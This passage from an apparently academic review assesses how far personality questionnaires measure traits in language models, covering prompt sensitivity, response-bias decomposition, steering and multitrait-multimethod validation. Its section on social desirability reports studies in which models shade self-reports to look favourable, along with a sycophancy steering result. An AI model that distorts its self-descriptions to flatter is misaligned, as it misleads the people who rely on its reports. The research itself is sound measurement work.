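where $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance between models, $\sigma^2_{res}$ is the variance left over, $n_p$ is the number of wordings and $n_i$ the number of items. This is the generalizability coefficient. Take an invented study in which the model variance is .10, the model-by-prompt variance is .15 and the residual is .30. The questionnaire has ten items.

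| Design and claim | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, claim about wordings in general | .10 / (.10 + .15 + .03) | .36 |
| Ten wordings, claim about wordings in general | .10 / (.10 + .015 + .003) | .85 |
| One wording, claim about that wording only | (.10 + .15) / (.10 + .15 + .03) | .89 |

With a coefficient of .36, the assessor may report how the models scored under this prompt but shouldn't rank them on extraversion, because a ranking from another wording would correlate only about .36 with this one. The error in the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of .6 points, so a gap would have to reach about 1.2 points before chance was an unlikely explanation. Two models picked at random from this population would typically differ by less than .4 points.

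A coefficient of .85 justifies ranking models by their average over the ten wordings, and the gap needed to rank one model above another falls to about .4 points. The claim extends to other wordings of the same sort, but not to other languages, because the study used only one. Users also can't use it to predict what a model will do under one particular prompt. The coefficient doesn't show whether the score measures extraversion.

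The .89 comes from the same data as the .36. According to the tutorial, a researcher may treat a condition as fixed when the conclusions are only about the cases tested, and its interaction with the respondent then counts as signal instead of error. Treating the prompt as fixed is legitimate for a company that will always deploy its models with one system prompt, because the respondent is then the model together with that prompt. It is a mistake when the goal is to describe the models in general, and a study that reruns a single prompt makes this mistake implicitly.

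With one wording, even an unlimited number of items would raise the coefficient only to .10/(.10 + .15), or .40. Eight wordings of the ten-item questionnaire would bring it just above .80. The same point applies to the 3 per cent of variance that Zierahn and colleagues found between models. Averaging a hundred scores helps much less if they all come from one wording, because they share its effect.

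For claims about levels, such as "this model scores above the human average", a wording that shifts every model's score also counts as error. The right statistic is then the dependability coefficient, which adds $\sigma^2_p/n_p$ to the denominator. If the prompt variance in the example were .05, the coefficient would be .30 with one wording and .81 with ten.

All these figures are estimates, and a study with few models or few wordings estimates the components poorly. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompts as a sample from a wider range of strategies, and it computes intervals around its coefficients instead of giving only single values. This is sensible because three families is a small sample.

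### What happens when wording, order or history changes

Researchers have known for some time that prompts affect these scores. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) identified five parts of a question that could influence a model's answer: the instruction, the item, the language, the labels of the choices and the order of the choices. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli put their conclusion in the title of *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2024). *CAPE* (2025) proposed testing a model with three variants each of temperature, option wording, option order, instruction and item wording, while keeping its earlier answers in the context.

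Another study, led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind, tested 18 models and found that larger instruction-tuned models answered reliably, while smaller or base models did not (St John's College, Cambridge, *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*). Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* that this work reached reliability comparable to people's only under specific prompt configurations.

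Tosato and colleagues measured the instability on a large scale. They gave 25 open models, with between 1 billion and 685 billion parameters, a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item questionnaire on three "dark" traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), and collected more than two million responses. One experiment put the questions into 250 random orders, and another used 100 paraphrases of each question, which a language model wrote and two of the researchers checked. Most of the experiments ran at temperature zero, so the variation came from the changes they made rather than from random sampling.

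Larger models were more consistent, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above .3 on the five-point scale. A question that receives a 4 in nine runs out of ten and a 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of exactly .3. If eight extraversion items varied like this independently, the standard deviation of their average would be about .1, but if they all moved together it would remain .3. A standard deviation of .3 would be serious if the models' scores differed by .1 and negligible if they differed by two points, so the standard deviation alone doesn't give a reliability coefficient.

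The larger models may also look more consistent partly because their scores moved towards the socially desirable ends of the scales, beyond the range typical of people. Tosato and colleagues note that scores near a limit have less room to vary.

Item order affected the answers because the researchers asked the questions one at a time and left the earlier questions and answers in view. If the model had received each question in isolation at temperature zero, order couldn't have mattered. An order effect therefore means that answering one item changes the answer to a later one. People show such effects too, but a personality score should not depend much on whether the item about quarrels comes before the item about energy.

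Paraphrasing increased the larger models' variability beyond what reordering alone produced. Including conversation history greatly increased variability in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters but reduced it in the four larger ones. That reduction comes from only four models and isn't necessarily a good sign. A large model may match its answers to the ones it has already given, so that the first few answers, whatever produced them, determine the rest.

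A model's self-reports can also stay stable while the way it comes across to observers changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played personas of varying intensity in long conversations. The self-reports of the most intense personas rose by only .20 on average from turn 6 to turn 18. Observers' ratings of the same personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points over the conversation, depending on how the prompt described the persona.

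Tosato and colleagues tested two changes that might make models' answers more consistent. Adapting the items to language models, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", left the answers about as variable as before. Letting models reason before answering generally increased variability. The researchers suggest that a model produces a different justification in each run and that these justifications lead to different ratings. They ran this second comparison at a temperature of .6, so chance also affected the answers.

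### What survives a change of language

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven instruments with 157 items, five times each in Chinese and English. They sent every item as a separate request, with no conversation history. Correlations between repeated runs were high for most models, but this is a weak result because each correlation is for a single model and shows only that it gives high ratings to the same items each time. Most models agree with statements about fairness and reject statements about enjoying cruelty, which is enough to produce a high correlation.

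Their identification test is more informative. They trained a classifier to identify which of the nine models had produced a set of answers. Guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. When they held out one run and trained on the others, accuracy reached about 84 per cent. When they trained on one language and tested on the other, the best results were 78 per cent from English to Chinese and 73 per cent from Chinese to English. The answers therefore contain stable information about the model, though some of it doesn't carry over from one language to the other.

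This information need not be about personality, because models also differ in which items they fail to answer. The models left 13 per cent of the items without a valid answer, even though the researchers repeated each failed request up to four times. The share was 38 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The classifier identified the right model in roughly 67 to 78 per cent of cases from the pattern of missing answers alone.

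Shao and colleagues also tried a second prompt with the same meaning. Much of the structure stayed the same, but some scores changed, with relatively small changes for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers used the first prompt in April 2026 and the second in June, so developers' updates to the models could account for some of the change.

Switching language could raise one trait score and lower another within the same model, and the size of the shift differed between models. In generalizability theory, this difference between models is called model-by-language variance. It means that a ranking of models obtained in English may not hold in Chinese.

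A 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science* shows how much scores can change with the prompt's language. According to PCWPlus' Hungarian news report *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, researchers gave five chatbots a 60-item Big Five questionnaire in English and Chinese, 30 times each. GPT-4o's openness averaged 4.74 in English and 4.03 in Chinese. After 30 repetitions, a gap of 0.71 on a five-point scale is unlikely to be sampling noise, and Shao and colleagues also found lower openness in Chinese across their nine models. An assessor can still say that GPT-4o describes itself as open in both languages, since both averages are well above the midpoint of 3. But a single figure for its openness has to be either for one specified language or an average over several.

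Translation may explain part of the gap, because a Chinese item can be a stronger or weaker statement than its English original, but it can't explain everything researchers have seen. UOC's *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used*, a university's account of its researchers' work, reports that ChatGPT's scores also changed when it talked with English speakers from different countries, and that it took on stereotypes of each country.

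### No trait, or a trait that depends on the situation

Tosato and colleagues measured only questionnaire ratings, which don't establish their conclusion that current models lack the "architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency". They acknowledge that self-reports may not capture behaviour and that nobody had formally validated either version of their questionnaires for models. A perfectly consistent model could give unstable answers to a question that hardly applies to it. The instability is strong evidence against relying on a score from one prompt, but weaker evidence that the model has no disposition.

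*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that models' scores varied a great deal on repeated measurement and were less stable than people's. But it describes models as having a "distributed" personality that changes with the input, not as having none. Few psychologists would infer that people have no personality, even though their behaviour also changes with the situation. Scientific American's *Polyglots Might Have Multiple Personalities* reports that native Chinese students in Hong Kong who were fluent in English appeared more assertive and extraverted when they spoke English.

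Like a person, a model has a reason to behave differently when the language, user or task changes, but reordering a questionnaire or paraphrasing it without changing its meaning gives the model no such reason. If we also excused score changes caused by reordering or paraphrasing as responses to the situation, no result would count against the existence of a trait.

A disposition that depends on the situation should also produce the same shift each time the situation recurs. Imagine two models that both average 3.5 on extraversion. The first scores 4.2 in small talk and 2.8 when debugging code, under all ten wordings of the prompt. The second scores anywhere between 2.8 and 4.2 in small talk, depending on the wording. Knowing the situation would let someone predict the first model's next score but not the second's. A study that reported only means and overall standard deviations could make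 the two models look alike.

In *PTCBENCH* (2026), models' personality scores varied very little over five trials under neutral conditions, but shifted when the researchers added locations and life events. The shifts were limited for models used on their own and much larger for AutoGen, a framework for building systems of agents, whose conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several locations. Before attributing this drop to the place, an assessor would want to see it repeat when the same place is described in different words.

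Even if the shifts recur, models may vary more than people. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play a population of characters, measured the characters' values after conversations on different topics, and checked whether the characters who ranked high on a value after one conversation still did after another. Every model tested was less stable than people, although the comparison favoured the models. This weakens the argument that models' scores vary only as much as people's do, but the models were older and were playing characters, so the result may not hold for a current assistant that isn't asked to play someone else.

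## Separating a trait from a habit of answering

A model can get the same score under every wording of a prompt because of a habit, such as choosing high numbers, rather than a trait. If it answers 4 to every item, its score on any questionnaire will be perfectly stable. Psychologists guard against this by mixing forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates more of the trait, with reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. A worrier should agree with the first and disagree with the second, so agreeing with both suggests a habit of agreeing. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff used this contrast in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (June 2026) and found that a habit of answering accounts for most of the differences between models on a standard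 personality questionnaire.

### One equation for the trait and the habit

Meyer and colleagues model respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait level, $b_i$ is the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The key $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait therefore shifts answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias shifts them in the same direction.

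Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. If $F_i$ is the respondent's mean raw answer to the forward-keyed items and $R_i$ the mean raw answer to the reverse-keyed items, then

$$F_i = \theta_i + b_i, \qquad R_i = 2m - \theta_i + b_i$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait. This gives an estimate of each:

$$\hat{\theta}_i = m + \frac{F_i - R_i}{2}, \qquad \hat{b}_i = \frac{F_i + R_i}{2} - m$$

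Suppose a model averages 4.0 on forward-keyed neuroticism items and 3.6 on reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is 3.2 and its bias is 0.8. An assessor who used only the forward-keyed items would report a neuroticism score of 4.0 and might call the model anxious. An assessor who used only the reverse-keyed items would rescore the 3.6 as 2.4 and might call it calm.

The same reasoning applies to a group of respondents. Differences in bias make $F$ and $R$ rise and fall together, and differences in the trait make one rise as the other falls. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the two means is $\sigma^2_b - \sigma^2_\theta$. Ignoring noise, each mean has the variance $\sigma^2_b + \sigma^2_\theta$, so their correlation $\rho$ is the ratio of these two quantities. Rearranging it gives the share of the variance between respondents that is due to bias:

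$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma^2_b}{\sigma^2_\theta + \sigma^2_b} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

A correlation of −1 means that respondents differ only in the trait, and +1 means that they differ only in bias. Noise pulls the correlation towards zero and the share towards a half, which makes people and models look more alike than they are.

### How much of the difference between models is bias

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, with each item in a fresh conversation, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. For neuroticism, 33 items were forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed. Across people, the mean answers to the two sets correlated at −.82, so bias, the tendency to answer the same way whichever way an item is keyed, accounted for (1 − .82)/2, or 9 per cent, of the variance. Across models the correlation was +.68, which puts the share due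 to bias at (1 + .68)/2, or 84 per cent. Over all five traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the variance between people and 81 to 90 per cent of the variance between models.

Five of the models gave the same answer to all 300 items. Without them, the correlations for the five traits were between +.55 and +.74, so the bias share would still be roughly 78 to 87 per cent. The correlations also barely changed when the researchers left out the reverse-keyed items with negations. This makes it less likely that the correlations arise because reverse-keyed items often contain a negation, which models handle unreliably.

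The trait estimates clustered near the midpoint on all five traits, so there is little evidence that the models all had the same marked level of neuroticism. If they had, that alone could have made the 84 per cent high, because it is a share of the differences between models.

Among the 46 open-weight models, which had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, larger models had slightly less bias, but the trend was not significant on any trait. The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, had less bias than the open-weight models. Their bias was about as large as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The forward and reverse means still correlated positively across these ten models, though more weakly, and ten is too few for a firm estimate. The headline shares therefore describe mid-sized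 open models better than they describe the leading commercial ones.

### Why consistency disappears when the items are balanced

The study also covered 24 measures of risk preference, with data from 1,507 people. Some measures were questionnaires and others were tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. Tasks can include an equivalent of reverse-keyed items. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to answer B will appear risk-seeking, so the risky lottery should be option A in some problems.

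The models' answers appeared less consistent on instruments with more reverse-keyed items. Across all 29 instruments (five trait scales and 24 risk measures), the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated −.95 with the average correlation between items after rescoring, but only −.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' average correlation between items was .61, and Cronbach's alpha was between .85 and .96. On balanced instruments, the average was close to zero, and alpha fell to −.52 on one task.

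A dominant response bias would produce this pattern. A model that tends to choose high numbers scores high on forward-keyed items and, after rescoring, low on reverse-keyed ones. Across models, items with the same key then correlate positively and items with opposite keys correlate negatively. In a balanced questionnaire, these correlations roughly cancel. The pattern held in ten combinations of prompting conditions, with correlations between −.83 and −.95, so a single prompt can't explain it. A high alpha on a mostly forward-keyed questionnaire is therefore no evidence that a model has the trait.

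### Which way the habit leans

People tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence. In 2023, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* tested three models for it by subtracting the mean of the rescored reverse-keyed items from the mean of the forward-keyed ones. This difference is exactly twice the bias $\hat{b}$. It was .6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the biases were .3 and .75 points. The average difference among about a million people was close to zero.

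All three of those models leaned towards agreement, but Meyer and colleagues found that some models lean towards agreement and others towards disagreement. The average bias of a group can therefore be small even if every model in it is strongly biased, so an assessor needs a figure for each model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) similarly found that some models strongly favoured "yes" in yes/no questions and others "no", and that current reasoning models still had extreme preferences.

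The direction of a bias is easy to get wrong. If a model has no preference for "yes" or "no", its rates of "yes" to "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" should add up to about 100 per cent. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on nearly 38,000 variations of questions, all about legal texts. Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to 38 per cent of the "agree" questions and 92 per cent of the "disagree" questions, a total of 130. Three other models totalled between 120 and 128, and GPT-4o totalled 98. By this test, four of the five lean towards "yes", so Braun's counts don't support the paper's conclusion that in English the models lean towards "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement.

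Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing how often the model answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" with how often it had picked the second option in a neutral version of the question. But "no" corresponds to the first option, so this comparison doesn't support the conclusion. In the English counts, all five models rejected a proposition more often when the prompt stated it than when the prompt offered two neutral alternatives.

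Some human tests include scales that detect habits of answering. In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) gave models the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical test with 567 true-or-false statements. They excluded Falcon-7B Instruct because it answered "true" 96 per cent of the time. Such a cut-off removes the worst cases, but models with a moderate bias still pass, so the assessor has to estimate the bias of those that remain.

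### Applying the decomposition to a steering vector

A steering experiment compares a model's answers with and without a vector, and the decomposition applies to the change. The usual score averages all the items after rescoring the reverse-keyed ones. If a proportion $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the change in that score is

$$\Delta S = \Delta\theta + (1 - 2p)\,\Delta b$$

Rescoring removes the bias completely only when half the items are reverse-keyed.

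As an illustration, imagine a vector labelled "extraversion" that raises raw agreement by 1.2 points on forward-keyed items and by 0.8 points on reverse-keyed items. The trait estimate rises by (1.2 − 0.8)/2, or 0.2, and the bias by (1.2 + 0.8)/2, or 1.0. The vector mostly makes the model agree more, but the score an assessor would report depends on the questionnaire:

| Questionnaire | Reported change in extraversion |
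|---|---|
| All items forward-keyed | +1.20 |
| 36 per cent reverse-keyed | +0.48 |
| Half reverse-keyed | +0.20 |
| All items reverse-keyed | −0.80 |

The 36 per cent figure is realistic. *semanticfa* (2026), which describes software for analysing questionnaire items, reports 18 reverse-keyed items in the 50-item version of a popular public-domain Big Five inventory. *Memory Inception* used 50 items from the same collection and rescored the reverse-keyed ones in the usual way, which can leave some bias. The paper's figure for drift in the other four traits may reveal part of this bias, because a general push towards agreement also moves the score of any trait whose items are not evenly split between normal and reverse-keyed.

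An assessor should therefore report the change in the trait estimate alongside the change in the bias, for the target trait and the other four, and include the raw means. The raw means also let readers check the scoring. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had to revise the scoring of their earlier audit of models as survey respondents. They reversed the models' answers to the 13 reverse-keyed items out of 68 before comparing them with people's answers, and the order of the models changed.

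In one respect, the decomposition works better for measuring the effect of steering than for describing a single model. The equation assumes that forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are equally extreme. If the reverse-keyed items for agreeableness are about insulting people and the forward-keyed ones are about mild courtesy, almost everyone will reject the insults more firmly than they accept the courtesy, which distorts both estimates. Comparing answers to the same items before and after steering cancels this distortion if it is constant.

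But the ends of the scale can distort the trait estimate. Suppose a vector raises every answer by one point, except those already at 5, and the unsteered model averages 4.5 on forward-keyed items and 2.0 on reverse-keyed ones. The forward mean can rise by only 0.5 while the reverse mean rises by 1, so the trait estimate falls by 0.25 even though the vector only increased agreement. Assessors can avoid this by using steering strengths at which few answers reach 1 or 5.

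Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found something similar with a real vector. Buchan computed a direction from the difference between Llama-3-8B's activations when it disagreed and when it agreed with users, and added it to make the model less sycophantic. The test presented each topic from both sides, which serves the same purpose as reverse keying. For example, one user thinks the Earth is flat and another thinks it is round. The vector reduced agreement on topics where the model had been agreeing with both sides, but it also reduced agreement with correct statements about established facts, including that the Earth is round. A test that presented only the false side would have missed this, because the model hardly ever agreed with the false statements even without the vector.

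The vector did more than make the model disagree in general. It cut agreement by 89 per cent on the sycophantic topics but by only 14 per cent on the correct facts, although the model had agreed with both more than 90 per cent of the time before steering. These results come from one small model, but they suggest that a vector can change a target behaviour and a habit of answering together.

Unrelated questions, such as whether Australia is larger than Asia, can miss a push towards "yes". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) steered two models and found almost no preference for "yes" on such questions. But the models said "yes" far more often when the questions were equally absurd and closer in subject to the main experiment. Reverse-keyed items avoid this weakness because they are about the trait itself.

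Response habits probably don't explain all of steering's effect on questionnaire answers. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built vectors to make four open models more or less willing to take risks. They then removed twelve directions representing superficial cues, including response format, quantities and the endorsement of questionnaire items. The vectors kept about 65 per cent of their effect on the models' self-reports. Since no list of such cues is complete, the share of the effect that doesn't depend on them could be smaller.

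### Why social desirability passes this test

A model that answers so as to appear agreeable will accept "kind" items and reject "unkind" ones. This raises its forward mean and lowers its reverse mean, just as a higher level of agreeableness would, so the trait estimate includes social desirability. Meyer and colleagues point this out and use it to argue that the bias they measured is something other than social desirability. A questionnaire with a bias estimate of zero can therefore still be affected by social desirability, and the trait share of 10 to 19 per cent in their models may include some of it.

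Assessors can detect social desirability bias by varying the incentive to make a good impression while keeping the trait the same. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* by changing the number of items in each prompt. A single item gave GPT-4 little evidence that it was taking a personality test. When the number rose from one to 20, its agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift across the five traits was 1.2 standard deviations of the human scores. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could usually identify a set of five items as part of a personality survey, and telling GPT-4 this directly had about the same effect as giving it five items at once.

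The researchers also rewrote the questionnaire so that all the items were keyed in the same direction. The average shift was .76 points with only forward-keyed items and .37 with only reverse-keyed ones. A growing tendency to agree would raise one of these figures and lower the other by the same amount, so their average, about .57, estimates the shift that agreement can't explain. This estimate is rough because the reversed items contained negations, which may have changed the answers in other ways.

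Salecha and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023, but later work with newer models found similar results. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 characters with known Big Five profiles and filled in the same questionnaire twice as each character, once when told to answer honestly and once when told to make a really good impression. With ordinary rating scales, the scores moved in the desirable direction for all nine models on all five traits, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant.

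This shows how far a model can distort its profile on a questionnaire, but not how much it does so when the questionnaire is given normally. A small gap between the two conditions also doesn't prove that the honest answers are accurate, because the model might already be presenting itself as favorably as it can in both. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* used a less direct instruction in 2024, comparing the answers a model would give anonymously with those it would give in public.

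Okada and colleagues also tried to prevent the distortion by pairing statements about different traits that were almost equally desirable and asking which described the character better. A tendency to give desirable answers should then have little effect on the choice. In this format, only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. The estimated profiles matched the intended ones somewhat less well than with rating scales, though most of the correlations were still at least .50. Part of that loss may be due to having less data, since the paired version collected 30 answers and the rating version 60.

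Frising and Balcells gave Llama a forced choice between statements that weren't matched for how attractive they sounded. This format rules out a habit of agreeing, but not a tendency to choose answers that make a better impression. If the extravert statements sounded more attractive than the introvert ones, a vector that strengthened this tendency could have raised Llama's extraversion score.

An assessor can also ask indirectly. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* reports that models avoid claiming less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly, but reveal them when the prompt sets up a context. If a model's direct answers are always more flattering than its indirect ones, the assessor has reason to distrust the direct answers.

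If all models shift their answers toward what is desirable, the shift is harder to notice because it doesn't make the models differ from each other. Shao and colleagues found that their nine models shared a profile of high scores on helpful and self-controlled behaviour and low scores on dominance and harmful intent. Only a test of behaviour could show whether this profile reflects traits or just a habit of answering.

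### How far the result reaches

Meyer and colleagues tested each model once, with no persona and at temperature zero. Temperature zero might turn a slight preference for "agree" into agreement every time, but it is unlikely to explain the main pattern, because the link between reverse-keyed items and consistency was just as strong when the researchers read the answer probabilities directly.

The items are a more serious limit, because they were all written for people. A model with a real disposition might default to the same number when a question makes no sense for it. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the models or the instruments are at fault. Balanced versions of questionnaires written for models, such as the one Contreras presents in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), could help to settle this, as could behavioural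 tests in which the trait sometimes favours option A and sometimes option B.

The study also doesn't show that induced personas are artefacts. If one model plays a shy character and then a sociable one, its trait estimates may differ greatly while its bias stays constant. An assessor can check this by applying the same formula with personas as the respondents and seeing whether the forward and reverse means correlate negatively. In 2023, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found limited separation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items across GPT-4's personas, and no clear separation across those of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

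More recent models seem to do better. On Okada and colleagues' matched pairs, where a tendency to agree can't help, they reproduced most of the assigned profiles reasonably well. This result and the persona-based validation by Serapio-García and colleagues both support the claim that prompts can control a profile. Neither conflicts with the finding that models differ mainly in bias by default.

Default models also differ in ways that bias doesn't explain. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) collected 74.9 million ratings from ten open models, which rated more than 100,000 words on qualities such as how exciting, moral or concrete they are. They separated the variation in ratings into what the models shared, each model's general tendency to give high or low numbers, its distinctive ratings of particular words, and noise. The distinctive ratings accounted for an average of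 16.9 per cent of the variance. A model's distinctive ratings on one quality were easier to predict from its own distinctive ratings on the others than from those of other models.

Wulff is an author of both studies, and the two results are compatible. Models can have stable quirks in how they judge particular words even if a neuroticism questionnaire mostly measures their preference for certain numbers. These quirks don't yet count as personality traits, because Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the quirks persist when the words appear in context and whether they predict anything the models do.

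## Checking that measures of one trait agree and different traits stay apart

A model's extraversion score can stay the same across wordings, on a questionnaire with balanced items, and still reflect something other than extraversion, such as a tendency to give attractive answers. An assessor can check this by measuring the trait again with a method that doesn't share the questionnaire's weaknesses. Psychologists call agreement between different measures of one trait convergent validity. They also look for discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different traits don't agree too closely. If a model's extraversion score predicted its agreeableness score as well as it predicted a second measure of extraversion, the assessor would have no reason to think the two names refer to different traits.

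Campbell and Fiske combined both checks in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). The matrix is a table of correlations between scores for at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. The methods should have as little in common as possible.

### Two traits and three methods

Suppose an assessor wants to measure extraversion and agreeableness in 200 personas that one model plays. Each persona fills in a questionnaire, and people rate a sample of its writing on both traits. The assessor also records the model's activations while it writes and calculates how far they lie along the direction for each trait (the projection). The table shows invented correlations, with each score's reliability in brackets.

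| | E, self-report | A, self-report | E, rated text | A, rated text | E, projection | A, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion (E), self-report | (.90) | | | | | |
| Agreeableness (A), self-report | .70 | (.90) | | | | |
| Extraversion, rated text | **.30** | .10 | (.90) | | | |
| Agreeableness, rated text | .10 | **.30** | .70 | (.90) | | |
| Extraversion, projection | **.30** | .10 | **.30** | .10 | (.90) | |
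| Agreeableness, projection | .10 | **.30** | .10 | **.30** | .70 | (.90) |

The bold figures compare two measures of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske called them validity values and set four conditions for them:

- They should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. With 200 personas, .30 is clearly above zero, though not impressive.
- They should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. They do, at .30 against .10.
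- They should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. They fall far short, at .30 against .70.
- The traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods the assessor uses. This requires at least three traits.

The failure of the third condition indicates a method effect, meaning that a score depends more on the method than on the trait being measured. We can estimate the size of this effect by treating each score as the sum of a trait part, a method part that affects both traits equally, and error. Measures of the same trait by different methods share only the trait part, so their correlation of .30 means that the trait part accounts for 30 per cent of the variance. Different traits measured by different methods correlate .10, so the traits themselves correlate .10/.30, or about .33. Using the same method raises the correlation between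 different traits from .10 to .70, so the method part accounts for 60 per cent of the variance and error for the remaining 10 per cent.

An assessor who had only the questionnaire would see two highly reliable scores with a correlation of .70 and might conclude that extraversion and agreeableness are nearly the same trait in this model. Zierahn and colleagues found that four of the Big Five merged into one, but they used only self-report, so we can't tell from their result whether the traits would also merge in ratings or behaviour. Averaging over methods helps, and in the example, using all three raises the trait's share of the variance from 30 to 56 per cent.

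Scores for different traits can correlate partly because they were measured the same way, and the cause can differ by method. In self-reports, it could be a tendency to give socially desirable answers. In projections, the directions for two traits might both track how cheerful the text is. In rated text, it could be a halo effect, where readers who like a text rate it highly on everything. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (2026) describes a study in which people rated self-descriptions written by seven chatbots and 70 humans. The raters tended to score the chatbots higher on every trait, especially emotional stability. The chatbots also described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the humans did, so a halo effect may not fully explain the higher ratings.

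### The strongest positive case

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to show that personality tests work on language models. The study, from Cambridge and Google DeepMind, tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

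The researchers needed respondents who differed from one another, so they combined 50 short biographies with five wordings of the instruction and five ways of presenting the answer options. This gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. The biographies mostly contained everyday details, such as a liking for mushroom ravioli or a job in an animal shelter. Each respondent answered two Big Five questionnaires from different research traditions, one with 300 items and one with 44, and 11 tests of related attributes. The researchers put each item in a separate prompt so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

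The researchers then correlated the scores from the two Big Five questionnaires. They required the correlation for the same trait to exceed the correlations for different traits by an average of at least .40. These are some of the results:

| Model | Same trait | Margin over different traits | Implied size for different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (base) | .00 | −.02 | .02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .28 | .09 | .19 |
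| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .28 | .56 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .82 | .39 | .43 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .48 | .42 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .51 | .39 |

The last column is the difference between the previous two, ignoring the signs of the correlations. Five of the 18 models, all instruction-tuned, reached the .40 margin, and two more came within .02 of it. Reliability followed a similar pattern. It averaged in the mid to high .90s for the instruction-tuned 62-billion-parameter PaLM, whereas alpha for the base version of the same size ranged from −.55 to .67.

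Even in the best models, different Big Five traits correlated at about .4, while in people they correlate only weakly. The traits were therefore distinct in these models, but less so than in people.

Personality scores also correlated with scores on related tests much as they do in people. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated .74 with valuing achievement and .73 with valuing conformity. In the instruction-tuned PaLM models, extraversion scores correlated with positive mood.

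A further experiment tested whether prompts could change one trait at a time. The prompts used adjectives from a list of 104, such as "silent" and "talkative", with qualifiers that set nine levels from extremely low to extremely high. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the requested level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least .80. Flan-PaLM 540B's median score moved by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4. Scores for the other traits stayed relatively stable, although conscientiousness and neuroticism moved somewhat. Setting all five traits at once was harder, but each trait still shifted by an average of at least 2.5 points in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o.

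The researchers recognised that their validity figures might partly reflect the similarity of the two methods, since both were questionnaires. They therefore had four of the models write social media updates under the same prompts, and used a tool called Apply Magic Sauce to estimate personality from the text. The questionnaire scores correlated .67 on average with these estimates, compared with .38 in an earlier study of people. As one would expect, Flan-PaLM's updates often included words such as "hate" and "stressed" when the prompt asked for extremely high neuroticism, and "happy" and "relaxing" when it asked for extremely low neuroticism.

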